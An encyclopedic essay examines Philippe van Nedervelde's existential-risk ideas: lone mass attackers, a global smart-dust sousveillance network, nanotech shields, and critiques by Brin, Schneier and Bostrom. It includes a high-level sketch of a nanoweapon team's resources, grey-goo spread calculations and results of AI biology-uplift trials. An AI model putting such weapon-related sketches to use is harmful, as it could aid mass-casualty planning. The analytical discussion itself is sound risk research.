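# Philippe van Nedervelde's proposals for safeguarding humanity against global catastrophe

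## The threat he set out to counter: mass destruction by a few people

Philippe van Nedervelde (born 1967) is a Belgian futurist and virtual-reality entrepreneur. From about 2006 to 2013 he argued that advancing technology would enable ever smaller groups, and eventually individuals, to kill on a mass scale. He proposed a worldwide system to detect attacks in preparation, counter those that went ahead, and maintain refuges in case both failed. The subject is part of the study of existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Van Nedervelde published little under his own name. His public record consists mostly of interviews, wiki entries and statements he made as a spokesman, so his own views are sometimes hard to distinguish from those of the organisations he spoke for.

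The fullest account of his career is the Lifeboat Foundation's promotional profile, *Philippe van Nedervelde, M.A. Comm., FLF*, which includes an appeal to help him work full-time as the foundation's spokesman. As a Belgian army reserve officer, he completed special training in defence against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. From 1997 he was the European representative of the Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology nonprofit. In 1999 he helped write its safety guidelines for molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way of manufacturing products atom by atom. In January 2004 he joined a group of outside experts on unconventional security threats, convened in Washington by a CIA analysis unit. He earned his living from E-spaces, a virtual-reality company whose customers included NASA and the European Commission. He also took up surveillance technology, particularly sousveillance,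 in which ordinary people monitor those in power and each other. At the Lifeboat Foundation he directed an "Informational Transparency Division".

The Lifeboat Foundation is an American nonprofit that says it encourages scientific progress while helping humanity survive existential risks and the misuse of powerful technologies. In an interview excerpted by the foundation, van Nedervelde said that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had convinced its founder, Eric Klien, that ever smaller groups could do ever more damage, and that Klien incorporated the foundation within months. Its first four programmes followed in August 2006, with eleven more planned, including an AntimatterShield. Van Nedervelde, then its "Chief Evangelist", told KurzweilAI that governments and corporations "only think short term" and that somebody had to look further ahead (*Lifeboat Foundation announces new existential-risk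 programs*, 2006).

The Lifeboat Foundation sorts its programmes into shields and preservers. According to a 2006 version of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation*, shields negate risks and preservers help people survive catastrophes. The foundation does not apply the labels strictly. On its current list, BioShield and NanoShield fit these definitions, since they are meant to stop biological and nanotechnological weapons. But SecurityPreserver is meant to prevent catastrophes through early warning, and the LifeShield Bunkers are a fallback for when the shields fail.

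### From cheaper weapons to the lone attacker

Van Nedervelde described these threats most fully in a 2013 interview with the science site io9, which Gizmodo carries as *Yes, One Person Could Actually Destroy the World*. He ranked four human-made dangers among the most serious: a deliberately caused pandemic, a global thermonuclear war, an artificial superintelligence unfriendly to humans, and weapons of mass destruction based on nanotechnology. He thought the pandemic was potentially the most pressing in the near term. He said humanity already had the technology to design effective pathogens, and that weaponized ones might kill nearly everyone, or everyone. For comparison, the interviewer, George Dvorsky, cited the 1918 influenza, a natural pandemic that killed 2.5% to 5% of the world's population.

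Nuclear war fits the rest of the model poorly because it requires states with arsenals. In van Nedervelde's account, NBIC convergence connects the other dangers. The term refers to the combined advance of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Progress in one field supplies tools to the others, as when better computing speeds up the design of molecules.

From this he derived what he called Asymmetric Destructive Capability, or ADC. As technology advances, he told io9, "there is ever less needed to destroy ever more". ADC is best read as a ratio, the damage an attacker can do divided by the people, money and skill the attack requires. Van Nedervelde claimed that NBIC convergence may make this ratio rise exponentially, but he offered no measurements to show that it is rising or how fast. The idea already had a history in military circles. Dvorsky quoted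 an American admiral, David Jeremiah, who in 1995 worried about "five smart guys" from a poor country using molecular manufacturing to overturn the balance of power.

The number of people needed for an attack could eventually fall to one. Such an attacker is called a SIMAD, short for "Single Individual, MAssively Destructive". In the notes to The Future And You (2008), a podcast on which he was a guest, van Nedervelde describes a SIMAD as "The Unabomber on steroids". The Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, was a mathematician who mailed bombs to scientists and executives for 17 years and killed three people. He had intelligence, patience and a grudge against industrial society, but the limited power of his bombs kept the death toll low. Van Nedervelde asked his listeners to imagine the same man with the products of NBIC convergence. He said he had lost sleep over it, and that people should fear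 smart individuals with a violent hatred of humanity more than a group like al-Qaeda.

The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, coined the term in a 2002 scenario, according to its *SIMAD and Lone Wolf Terrorism Prospects and Potential Strategies*.

Van Nedervelde put no numbers on the step from few attackers to one, but simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Suppose that one in a million of the people able to carry out such an attack would want to. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 0.1%. If a million have it, the chance is about 63%, and at ten million it is close to certainty. The danger grows as the ability spreads, even if people become no more malicious.

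### The nanoweapon of 2040

His most specific prediction concerns nanotechnology. A small team bent on massive destruction, he told io9, would need off-the-shelf manufacturing equipment able to make "seed" machines that copy themselves, along with:

- four mediocre engineers with doctorates in the field
- four off-the-shelf supercomputers
- four months of development time, possibly less
- four release points chosen for the world's prevailing winds

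The interview puts the date at 2040, give or take ten years. It reports that the nanorobotics theorist Robert Freitas and others had verified the estimate, but it includes no calculation.

The scenario describes how few resources the weapon would require in a world that already had molecular nanotechnology. "Mediocre" means that the attack needs no rare talent. "Off-the-shelf" means that someone has already invented the manufacturing equipment, made it reliable and put it on the market, and the four months do not include that work. The date of 2040 depends entirely on whether such a world is possible, which is a separate question.

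Other forecasters of the time were more divided. Between October and December 2013, The Millennium Project surveyed some 50 experts on lone attackers. On average, they expected one to use a weapon of mass destruction around 2033. For an attack killing 100,000 people or more, the average answer fell before 2050, but half the panel expected it after 2075 or never, and nobody chose a date in between. The panel also disagreed with van Nedervelde's emphasis on nanotechnology. When the experts were asked which field a lone attacker would draw on, 57.5% of their responses were biotechnology and synthetic biology.

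### Why the model leads to early detection

Deterrence works by threatening an attacker with retaliation. During the Cold War there were two main parties, and each knew where the other was and had a country to lose. A lone attacker may stay anonymous, may have nothing that anyone could threaten, and may welcome his own death along with everyone else's. According to *MAPPS*, an entry in the wiki of the P2P Foundation, a network that studies peer-to-peer cooperation, Van Nedervelde hoped to replace nuclear deterrence with a system in which everyone can see everyone else, so that nobody has the opportunity to prepare a large attack.

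Ordinary policing has a different weakness. Much of it begins after a crime, and some failures are tolerable because most crimes are small. Responding afterwards and tolerating some failures are not adequate when a single attack could kill most of a city's people. Conspirators must also recruit, talk and move money, which leaves evidence for investigators to find, and a person working alone does much less of this. The Millennium Project's experts guessed that the preventive measures they discussed, such as profiling and monitoring communications, would stop 53.5% of SIMAD attacks on average, with individual answers ranging from 2% to 100%. If that average were correct and there were ten independent attackers, the chance of stopping all ten would be about one in 500.

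Van Nedervelde therefore emphasised finding attackers early. He told io9 that "precautions, prevention, early warning and effective defensive countermeasures" were all possible, and he even suggested psychological screening to spot future SIMADs while they were young. The Lifeboat Foundation argues similarly for its SecurityPreserver programme, on the grounds that defences are imperfect and warning is needed while an attack is still being planned.

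The argument from this threat to early detection is weaker than it looks, though, because the secrecy and lack of accomplices that make a lone attacker hard to deter and police also make him hard to detect. The argument holds only if some method can detect what police cannot, which is why van Nedervelde came to propose sensors in the air.

### Barrat's objection

Dvorsky put the idea of a lone destroyer to a second guest, James Barrat, whose book *Our Final Invention* warns about superintelligent machines. Barrat shared the general alarm but did not believe that one person could build an AI strong enough "to go catastrophically rogue". He compared the task to the Manhattan Project, which cost $26 billion in 2013 dollars, rather than to the kind of insight a lone genius occasionally has. He doubted that a small team could do it either, and certainly not before competitors such as IBM, Google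 and the American defence research agency DARPA. He also questioned the assumption that small organisations need more watching than large ones, and called the US National Security Agency a greater danger to the American constitution than al-Qaeda.

This puts building an unfriendly superintelligence, one of van Nedervelde's four dangers, beyond the reach of the SIMAD, though a large laboratory could still build one by mistake. It does not affect the biological case. The effect on nanotechnology is mixed, because inventing the first self-copying machine might well take another Manhattan Project, but van Nedervelde's team of four buys its equipment rather than inventing it.

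Barrat's point is about building AI, whereas ADC mostly involves using what others have built. Dvorsky noted at the time that a malevolent group might obtain sophisticated code, make a few changes and release it, or might use simpler AI to develop something stronger. Misuse of existing AI is the more relevant possibility in 2026, because anyone can download capable models that cost their developers fortunes to train.

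### The premise against the evidence of 2026

The best experimental test of whether AI makes biological weapons work easier for amateurs is a randomized trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. All the participants had internet access, and half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. They received training only in safety and general use of AI. Their tasks together modeled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

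Only 4 of 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and tended to get further into each procedure before failing. Across all tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be nil or slightly negative. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

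This result counts against van Nedervelde's premise, at least for the least skilled people. These novices had easy access to knowledge but still lacked practical laboratory skill. The result is weak evidence, though, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, since models and users both improve. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate exercises, whereas a real attacker would have to manage all of this alone. Van Nedervelde was also concerned with more capable people than these novices. He spoke of smart people, and the members of his nanoweapon team had doctorates.

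Later models look more worrying. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety assessment published in September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, though not novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two slightly earlier models defines the threshold for known weapons in terms of help to someone with only a basic technical background. That is close to the mechanism of ADC, in which a machine substitutes for years of training. But it is a developer's judgement made to set safeguards, and no one has shown in a laboratory that such a person would succeed. Anthropic also found that the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace the scarce human expertise needed to design a new pathogen. The same month, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude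 AI* (2026), the company blocked users, all of them scientists, whose work could have supported the development of biological weapons.

The clearest evidence that attacks are getting cheaper comes from computer crime. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agents, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Attackers combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models. The combination works faster and searches more thoroughly than a human, and it costs little to run. The resources needed for an attack have plainly fallen, but the damage per attack has not risen to match. The agency described nothing resembling mass killing, found no new kinds of weakness being exploited, and thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had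 seen.

A week later, in December, the agency gave a sharper warning. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, and the agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This warning was about what the strongest models can do under test, whereas the November one was about the tools criminals already had. How soon criminals' tools match those models matters a good deal for van Nedervelde's argument. It also matters that the attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency cautioned in November that this may change if its makers start to prioritise stealth.

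## A worldwide sensor network open to everyone

To find attackers whom the police would miss, van Nedervelde proposed filling the air with smart dust, a network of tiny wireless sensors known as motes. The network would cover the whole world, and anyone could use it. He named it Panoptic Smart Dust Sousveillance, or PSDS. "Panoptic" means taking in everything in one view. Steve Mann, a pioneer of wearable computing at the University of Toronto, coined the word "sousveillance" in 1998, according to *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance*.

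*SecurityPreserver*, a paper from about 2007 that van Nedervelde wrote with other members of the Lifeboat Foundation's Scientific Advisory Board, sets out the politics of the sensor network. He described its physical details in a 2013 interview carried by Gizmodo, in which he spoke for himself.

### How the network would work

A mote combines a sensor, a small computer, a transmitter and a power supply. The motes of 2013 measured about a cubic millimetre. Van Nedervelde expected them to shrink to "50 cubic microns or smaller". At that size they would float like dust and run on sunlight. He imagined an average of three per cubic yard of the lower atmosphere. The 2007 paper gives them "chemsniffers" as well as eyes and ears, and these chemsniffers would matter most for detecting a biological or chemical weapon.

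A mote is too weak to send data far, so it has to relay data through its neighbours. Van Nedervelde and his co-authors favoured a full mesh, in which every mote can relay for every other and the rest route around any mote that fails. In a star, the simplest kind of sensor network, each sensor reports to a central station along a single path, so one broken link loses the data. Each mote in the mesh determines its own place in the network from which neighbours it can reach, how near it is to a gateway, and how much traffic it is carrying. Nobody has to position or tune the motes by hand, which would be impossible with drifting dust.

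People could not watch all this output, so van Nedervelde assumed that "pattern-spotting machines" would do most of the watching. He did not explain which patterns they would look for or who would receive the alarms. He gave more detail about the display, describing his own invention, the Panoptic C-Thru system, which merges the pictures from many 360-degree cameras into one three-dimensional image so that a guard can look through a building's walls and floors. The system also had facial recognition, but nobody had yet installed the system when the paper described it. PSDS was supposed to give everybody a view similar to the one C-Thru gives a building's owner.

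He summed up the aim as "Everyone has Eyes and Ears Everywhere", or the 4 Es. Citizens could check on ministers, police, armies, corporations and the press, and officials could check on citizens. His two accounts differ on who would own the system. In the 2007 paper, several independent citizens' networks would run alongside state ones. In 2013 he described a network that the world's citizens would build, maintain and operate for themselves.

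The citizens' version was called the People's P2P Panopticon. The peer-to-peer community would fund, develop and maintain an open-source platform and give it to humanity as a "peace-gift". Open source would help with trust because outsiders could check the software for backdoors, but they could not tell from the code whether the motes overhead were actually running it. The paper's short description includes no budget, technical design or procedure for settling disputes.

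### Two quintillion motes

Van Nedervelde gave a density of three motes per cubic yard, or 3.9 per cubic metre, but no total. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so the lowest kilometre of air has a volume of about 5.1 × 10^17 cubic metres and would hold about 2 × 10^18 motes, or two quintillion. This agrees with the phrase "quintillions of sensors" in the 2007 paper. It comes to 250 million motes for each person alive, and about 200 in a medium-sized room.

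Their weight depends on whether "50 cubic microns" means a volume of 50 cubic micrometres (µm³) or, more loosely, a cube 50 micrometres wide, which has 2,500 times the volume. The estimates below assume solid silicon cubes, still air and visible light.

| | Volume of 50 µm³ | Cube 50 µm wide |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a mote | 3.7 µm | 50 µm |
| Mass of a mote | 0.12 nanograms | 0.29 micrograms |
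| Mass of all motes | about 230 tonnes | about 580,000 tonnes |
| Time to fall one kilometre | about 8 days | a little over an hour |
| Finest detail visible from one metre | about 18 cm | about 1.3 cm |

Industry could supply either quantity of material, and ten lorries could carry the smaller one. The larger motes, however, would sink quickly. Wind would keep some of them up, but replacing the full set even once a day would take over 200 million tonnes a year. A hollow or feathery shape would slow their fall. The smaller motes would stay up for days, but their lenses would be too narrow to make out a face from across a table. Many motes might overcome this by combining their images, if each could determine its position very precisely.

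The totals also leave out power, communication and data. In full sun, a solar cell with 20% efficiency would give the smaller mote about 3 billionths of a watt and the larger one about half a millionth. Indoors, where a secret laboratory would probably be, it would give perhaps a thousandth of that. Radio links between devices this small reach only a few millimetres unless the antenna is much bigger, but motes at van Nedervelde's density would float about 60 centimetres apart, too far to form a mesh. If each mote sent one bit per second, the network would produce 250 petabytes per second. An adult would also inhale roughly 50 motes a day, which is very little dust by weight, but nobody knows the long-term effects of inhaling electronics.

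Real devices are still far from this. The Berkeley project that made smart dust famous produced a solar-powered node of 16 cubic millimetres in 2002, about 130,000 times the volume of the larger mote. In 2022 engineers at the University of Washington presented battery-free sensors that scatter on the wind like dandelion seeds, but these come down again. In December 2025 teams at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan announced light-powered robots that can sense temperature and run a program. They measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, only some 24 times the volume of the larger mote, but they swim in liquid, and researchers read their signals through a microscope. Keeping such a small computer aloft, powered and in contact now looks much harder than shrinking it.

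### Replacing mutually assured destruction

Van Nedervelde's doctrine for using the network was MAPPS, short for Multi-laterally Assured Pervasive Permanent Sur-/Sous-veillance. He chose the name to echo MAD, or mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine under which neither superpower would attack because the other could still destroy it in return. According to the P2P Foundation entry, MAPPS would replace a balance of nuclear force between two sides with a balance of information among many.

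Because nobody could prepare an attack unseen, MAPPS should in principle work even against attackers whom the threat of retaliation does not deter. Detecting an attack in preparation does not stop it, so the 2007 paper describes PSDS as one part of a global immune system, in which the network detects attacks and coordinates the response while programmes such as NanoShield neutralise them. The entry on MAPPS mentions a forthcoming full white paper, which might have explained how an alarm leads to action, but the link is still a placeholder.

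How well the network would work depends on the attacker. A state building weapons in secret needs factories, test sites and thousands of people, all of which motes could observe. Van Nedervelde and his co-authors expected the network to settle disputes like those over Iraq's supposed weapons and Iran's nuclear ambitions. That would be a real gain for arms control. But the network would not stop a government willing to arm openly, as North Korea has done, and it would do little about existing nuclear missiles, whose owners can launch them within minutes. It could also make nuclear war more likely. Countries hide mobile launchers so that some would survive a surprise attack, and an enemy who could see every launcher might be tempted to strike first.

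Terrorist groups are the easiest to detect, because they leave more evidence than a lone attacker and cannot easily keep the air out of every place they use. The authors thought PSDS would expose al-Qaeda and catch any successor at "the earliest budding stage", which seems reasonable if the network works at all.

The SIMAD, the lone attacker who worried van Nedervelde most, is the hardest to catch. If 1,000 of 8 billion people were preparing mass murder, and the machines flagged 99% of them and one in a thousand of everyone else, there would be 990 correct alarms and about 8 million false ones, or about 8,000 innocent people for each attacker flagged. Investigators with PSDS could look at each suspect more closely, and many cases would clear up quickly. But a biologist making a weapon may do much the same lab work as one making a vaccine, and the machines would have few past cases, or none,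 from which to learn the difference. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an anonymous essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, the danger is smaller, but an even larger share of the alarms would be false.

### Evasion and enforcement

The 2007 paper lists three ways to defeat smart dust:

- filtering the air of a room or building until no motes remain
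- releasing nanoweapons that destroy every mote in an area, such as a whole country
- communicating through direct links between brains and computers, which leave no keystrokes to observe

Van Nedervelde and his co-authors replied that all of these would be "fairly easy to detect". This is plausible for the nanoweapons, because a country without motes would show up as a hole in the network. It is much less convincing for clean rooms. Chip factories, drug makers and high-security biology laboratories already filter their air for good reasons, and these are the kinds of places where someone might make a nanoweapon or a pathogen. A gap in the dust there would not be evidence of a weapon. Somebody would have to put sensors or inspectors inside, so detection would depend on ordinary inspection. It is also not clear what a mote could detect about brain links.

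The authors thought the worse problem was what happens after detection. If nobody acts against those who evade the network, they wrote, ordinary citizens could become completely transparent while a dictatorship keeps working in secret, which they called "the worst of all worlds". The benefits they promised for relations between states therefore depend on a ban on evasion, but they did not say who would enforce it. Sanctions might persuade a small country to let the dust in, but forcing a nuclear power to do so would risk the war that MAPPS is supposed to prevent. Democracies would also have difficulties, and the authors thought the United States might need a constitutional amendment.

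This gap is more serious than any of the engineering problems because better sensor motes would not close it. The doctrine removes the need to threaten attackers with retaliation only if someone can credibly threaten those who opt out.

### Privacy and unequal power

In the interview on Gizmodo, van Nedervelde conceded that PSDS would end "absolute privacy", but he thought most people would keep an acceptable "relative privacy" because machines would do most of the watching. He and his co-authors were blunter in their paper, writing that people would keep only the privacy of their own thoughts and calling this an extremely high price. They expected societies to accept this only after all the alternatives had failed, and only if the transparency was truly mutual.

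Relative privacy and the 4 Es are hard to combine. If anyone may look through any mote, stalkers and blackmailers can do so too, and people have privacy only until someone takes an interest in them. Restricting access to machines would leave most people without eyes and ears everywhere and give enormous power to whoever controls the machines. A compromise, such as open access to government offices and access to homes only by court order, would require an authority that citizens trust to apply the rules.

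Van Nedervelde compared his network to the "transparent society" of the scientist and novelist David Brin. In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his 1998 book on the subject, Brin imagines two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In the first, the pictures go only to the police. In the second, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Street crime almost disappears from both cities, but only in the second can citizens hold the police to account.

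Brin's second city keeps cameras out of some indoor places and treats homes as "sacrosanct", but PSDS has no such limit. Van Nedervelde even expected it to end domestic violence, which would require monitoring inside homes. Brin wanted to keep the powerful accountable, and watching streets and offices is enough for that. Van Nedervelde wanted to catch people building weapons alone, and a network that excluded homes would miss anyone working in a spare room. Brin's case for openness therefore does little to support monitoring homes, the most intrusive part of van Nedervelde's plan.

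Even Brin's milder version has critics. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security expert Schneier (2008) argued that mutual disclosure fails when one side is much stronger. A police officer who learns your name can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but learning the officer's name gives you no comparable power. Schneier described existing power as an exponent on the value of new information. Boing Boing (2008) added that nobody can be sure the powerful are disclosing everything, citing a separate high-security system that the British tax authority kept for the very rich.

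Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that citizens can pool their power through campaign groups, which have the time and skill to use information well. He also asked who would decide which people are powerful enough to be watched, since elites would probably control that decision too. He used restaurants as an example of how openness can protect privacy. Diners rarely eavesdrop because others would see them leaning over, whereas paper screens between the tables would let them listen unnoticed.

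Schneier agreed with part of this. He described a teenage suspect, Erik Crespo, who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player after a shooting in New York. The detective denied under oath questioning him. Once the recording came out, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. Schneier concluded that recording the police reduces their advantage, but recording everyone increases it.

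Schneier's argument is the stronger one for PSDS. A person with one lawyer can use a single recording, but only someone with vast computing power can use the output of two quintillion motes, so giving everyone equal access to it would not give them an equal ability to analyse it. Campaign groups could narrow the gap, especially as AI makes analysis cheaper, but states and large companies also benefit from that.

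### Bostrom's state-run alternative

The best-known later argument for surveillance on this scale is the vulnerable world hypothesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2019. According to the hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from causing harm, no one can reliably make states cooperate, and some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom argues that stabilising such a world in general would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

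Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI interprets the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious. He told Cherwell, a student newspaper in Oxford, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and only identifies what general protection would require.

Bostrom's scheme is closer to existing technology, since it needs wearable cameras rather than flying sensor dust. It also includes the enforcement that MAPPS lacks, since states would act on the alarms and global governance would deal with states that refused to take part. But it gives up the mutual openness on which van Nedervelde insisted. Bostrom considers safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the data, but citizens could not watch the officers at will.

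One critic, the economist Hanson (2018), doubts in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Another, the astronomer Ćirković, suggests in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that societies map possible technologies in advance so they can steer away from the dangerous ones. He also argues that totalitarianism creates some of the people who want to destroy the world. His example is a physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade after suffering in the Cultural Revolution. If he is right, expanded surveillance could produce some of the attackers it is supposed to catch. That applies to PSDS too, since van Nedervelde's typical SIMAD is an intelligent person with a grudge against society. However, Ćirković's evidence is mostly literary,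 and he does not measure the effect.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) is wary of Bostrom's solution but asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves liberties intact. He sees plenty of room for improvement, because most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among parties with different motives. Van Nedervelde wanted something close to this from his parallel networks, but in the 4 Es he assumes that universal access is a sufficient safeguard and so leaves out Nielsen's question about safeguards.

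By 2026, AI could spot patterns in surveillance data, but the sensor dust was not yet available. AI models can transcribe speech, describe video and search records in volumes that no police force could hire enough people to handle. They mostly work on data from phones, fixed cameras and online accounts, which companies and governments control. The classifiers that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 resemble the early warning that van Nedervelde had in mind. These programs monitor what people ask the company's AI and what it answers, in order to block help with biological weapons. They don't need sensor dust because the conversations take place on Anthropic's own service. Users, however, cannot examine the company's activity the way it can examine theirs.

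## Defences and refuges if detection fails

If the sensor network missed an attack, or nobody acted on its alarm, another defence would have to stop the weapon. The Lifeboat Foundation's plan for nanotechnology is NanoShield, which Michael Vassar and the nanorobotics theorist Robert Freitas wrote in 2006. Van Nedervelde promoted it as the foundation's spokesman. The plan is a response to ecophagy, the consumption of the living environment by self-copying machines, popularly called "grey goo".

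Van Nedervelde considered biological weapons and new diseases the more immediate danger, but the countermeasures he described were for nanotechnology. The proposal leaves biological threats to a sister programme, BioShield, which would spend $100 billion on speeding up defences against viruses, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ*. The foundation also has cheaper ideas, such as better software for screening DNA orders and a confidential hotline where any experimenter, including an amateur hacker, could get safety advice.

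### How fast could replicators spread?

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly ecophagy could proceed. He started with a minimal machine of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. With nothing to hold it back, the population's mass would grow as

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ the replication time. One machine weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and the carbon in all living things would make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of copies. Getting from one to the other takes about 76 replication times, or just over two hours.

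Self-copying machines drifting on the wind from a single release point would need about a month to cover the Earth, though 10,000 release points would cut that to six hours. Some designs also need more sulphur than living things contain, and the shortage could slow copying up to 41-fold.

Waste heat is the limit that matters most for defence. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 megajoules (MJ), so a population that copied itself too quickly would boil the water in its own food. If it kept global warming to about 4°C, roughly the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring, it would need about 20 months to finish. His figures for the last doubling of the population show how much depends on energy efficiency:

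| Warming of the Earth's surface | Shortest last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

The heat from self-replicating machines would be detectable early because it depends on how fast they are building, rather than how much they have already converted. Machines with a 100-second copying time would give off enough heat to cause 19°C of warming after converting only 0.001% of the biosphere. Freitas therefore recommended constant infrared monitoring from satellites.

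But the 100 MJ figure is an assumption that Freitas took from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, who thought it typical of methods not designed to save energy. Drexler also thought that 0.1 MJ might be possible in theory, in which case the final doubling could happen overnight with only 4°C of warming. Freitas considered this unlikely for early designs, noting that plants, even after their long evolution, still use about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

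A deliberate attacker might also avoid living matter. In Freitas's "gray dust" scenario, airborne machines feed on sunlight and carbon dioxide until they block out the sun. Starting from one machine, they would take 1.85 days to reach 1% of full opacity, when existing instruments could first detect the dimming. Full opacity would follow about three and a half hours later. Freitas still expected early detection, because dust monitors like those in chip factories might find the machines at far lower densities. But the monitors would have to be running beforehand, and the defences ready too.

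### The immune system and its dangers

NanoShield would use machines distributed across the environment to sense replicators and respond to them. Drexler had already proposed an active shield of this kind, but the foundation says its version is better because it adds non-specific responses to specific ones. In the body, a non-specific response such as fever works against many invaders, while a specific one targets an invader the body has learned to recognise. Similarly, NanoShield could slow an unfamiliar replicator while its operators designed a countermeasure.

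Freitas estimated that about 10²¹ nanorobots could visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, spending 100 seconds on each. Together they would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. If a redwood contained a milligram of hostile machines, roughly 100 million, the robots in the tree would come across one in about a tenth of a second.

A defending force could be smaller than the attacking one. If a defensive robot takes 10 seconds to disable a machine that needs 100 seconds to copy itself, defenders with a tenth of the attackers' mass can stop the attackers' numbers from growing. Defenders can also build up stocks in advance, they do not have to spend effort on copying or hiding, and wrecking a machine is easier than building one. The hardest attackers to stop would multiply in secret and then switch from copying to destroying. Freitas thought that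 only the stocks built in advance would remain fully effective at that stage.

He proposed countering gray dust by launching 88 kg of robots from each of a million sites. Together they would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. That is too slow to prevent a blackout that arrives within hours of the first dimming, but the robots could catch up because the dust stops growing exponentially once its machines shade each other.

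The Lifeboat Foundation admits that the owners of such a shield could use it to oppress people, and that a software bug or hackers could make the shield itself destructive. The system in Freitas's example, which inspects every cell, would have machines inside every human body, and whoever controlled them would have more power than any secret police. Van Nedervelde's sensor network was supposed to let citizens watch the authorities, but the foundation's FAQ includes no similar check on NanoShield's owners. The danger from bugs and hackers is easier to reduce. Freitas preferred defensive robots that cannot copy themselves, so a faulty one could not multiply, though hackers could still misuse the robots already in place.

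### Fog, shades, pulses and radiation

In his 2013 interview, van Nedervelde suggested utility fog, solar shades, electromagnetic pulses and targeted radiation as emergency defences against nanoweapons. Gizmodo covers them in one sentence without explaining how they would work. How useful they would be depends on how the attacking machines are powered and built.

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall conceived utility fog. He told io9 that it began as an imaginary foam seat belt that would fit itself around the passenger. In later versions, microscopic robots link arms to form any shape, so a curtain of them might filter replicators out of the air. Only this one of the four measures could separate the replicators from the living things around them, but making it requires the same molecular nanotechnology as making the weapon.

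Solar shades would cut off the sunlight that powers gray dust, but they would also deprive plants of light, and they wouldn't stop machines that eat plants. Electromagnetic pulses look like an even weaker defence. They destroy electronics by driving currents through wires, and a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across would pick up very little energy. Many of Drexler's designs also compute with moving rods instead of electric currents. A strong pulse would be more likely to disable power grids and the defenders' own sensors.

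Radiation is a better-supported defence. Freitas calculated that the ultraviolet light in sunshine would disable the smallest gray dust machines unless they carried a layer of graphite about 0.2 micrometres thick. A stronger beam might penetrate this shielding, but it would also burn nearby living things.

### A $30,000 question

On 7 January 2008, Van Nedervelde helped launch a fund for NanoShield. He conceded that it would not soon pay for "massive utility fog curtains or orbiting laser platforms", but added that "we can do something today", according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008). The fund's first goal was a $30,000 theoretical study by Freitas of whether ecophagy is possible.

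The study concerned diamond mechanosynthesis, in which tiny tools build diamond by pressing atoms into place one at a time. Freitas explained in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”* that his early calculations showed it working very reliably at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, atoms also have enough energy for unwanted reactions. A single misplaced atom could ruin a replicator's copy of itself, since each step builds on the one before. A desktop factory could refrigerate its workspace and check for errors, but a microscopic replicator has no room for either.

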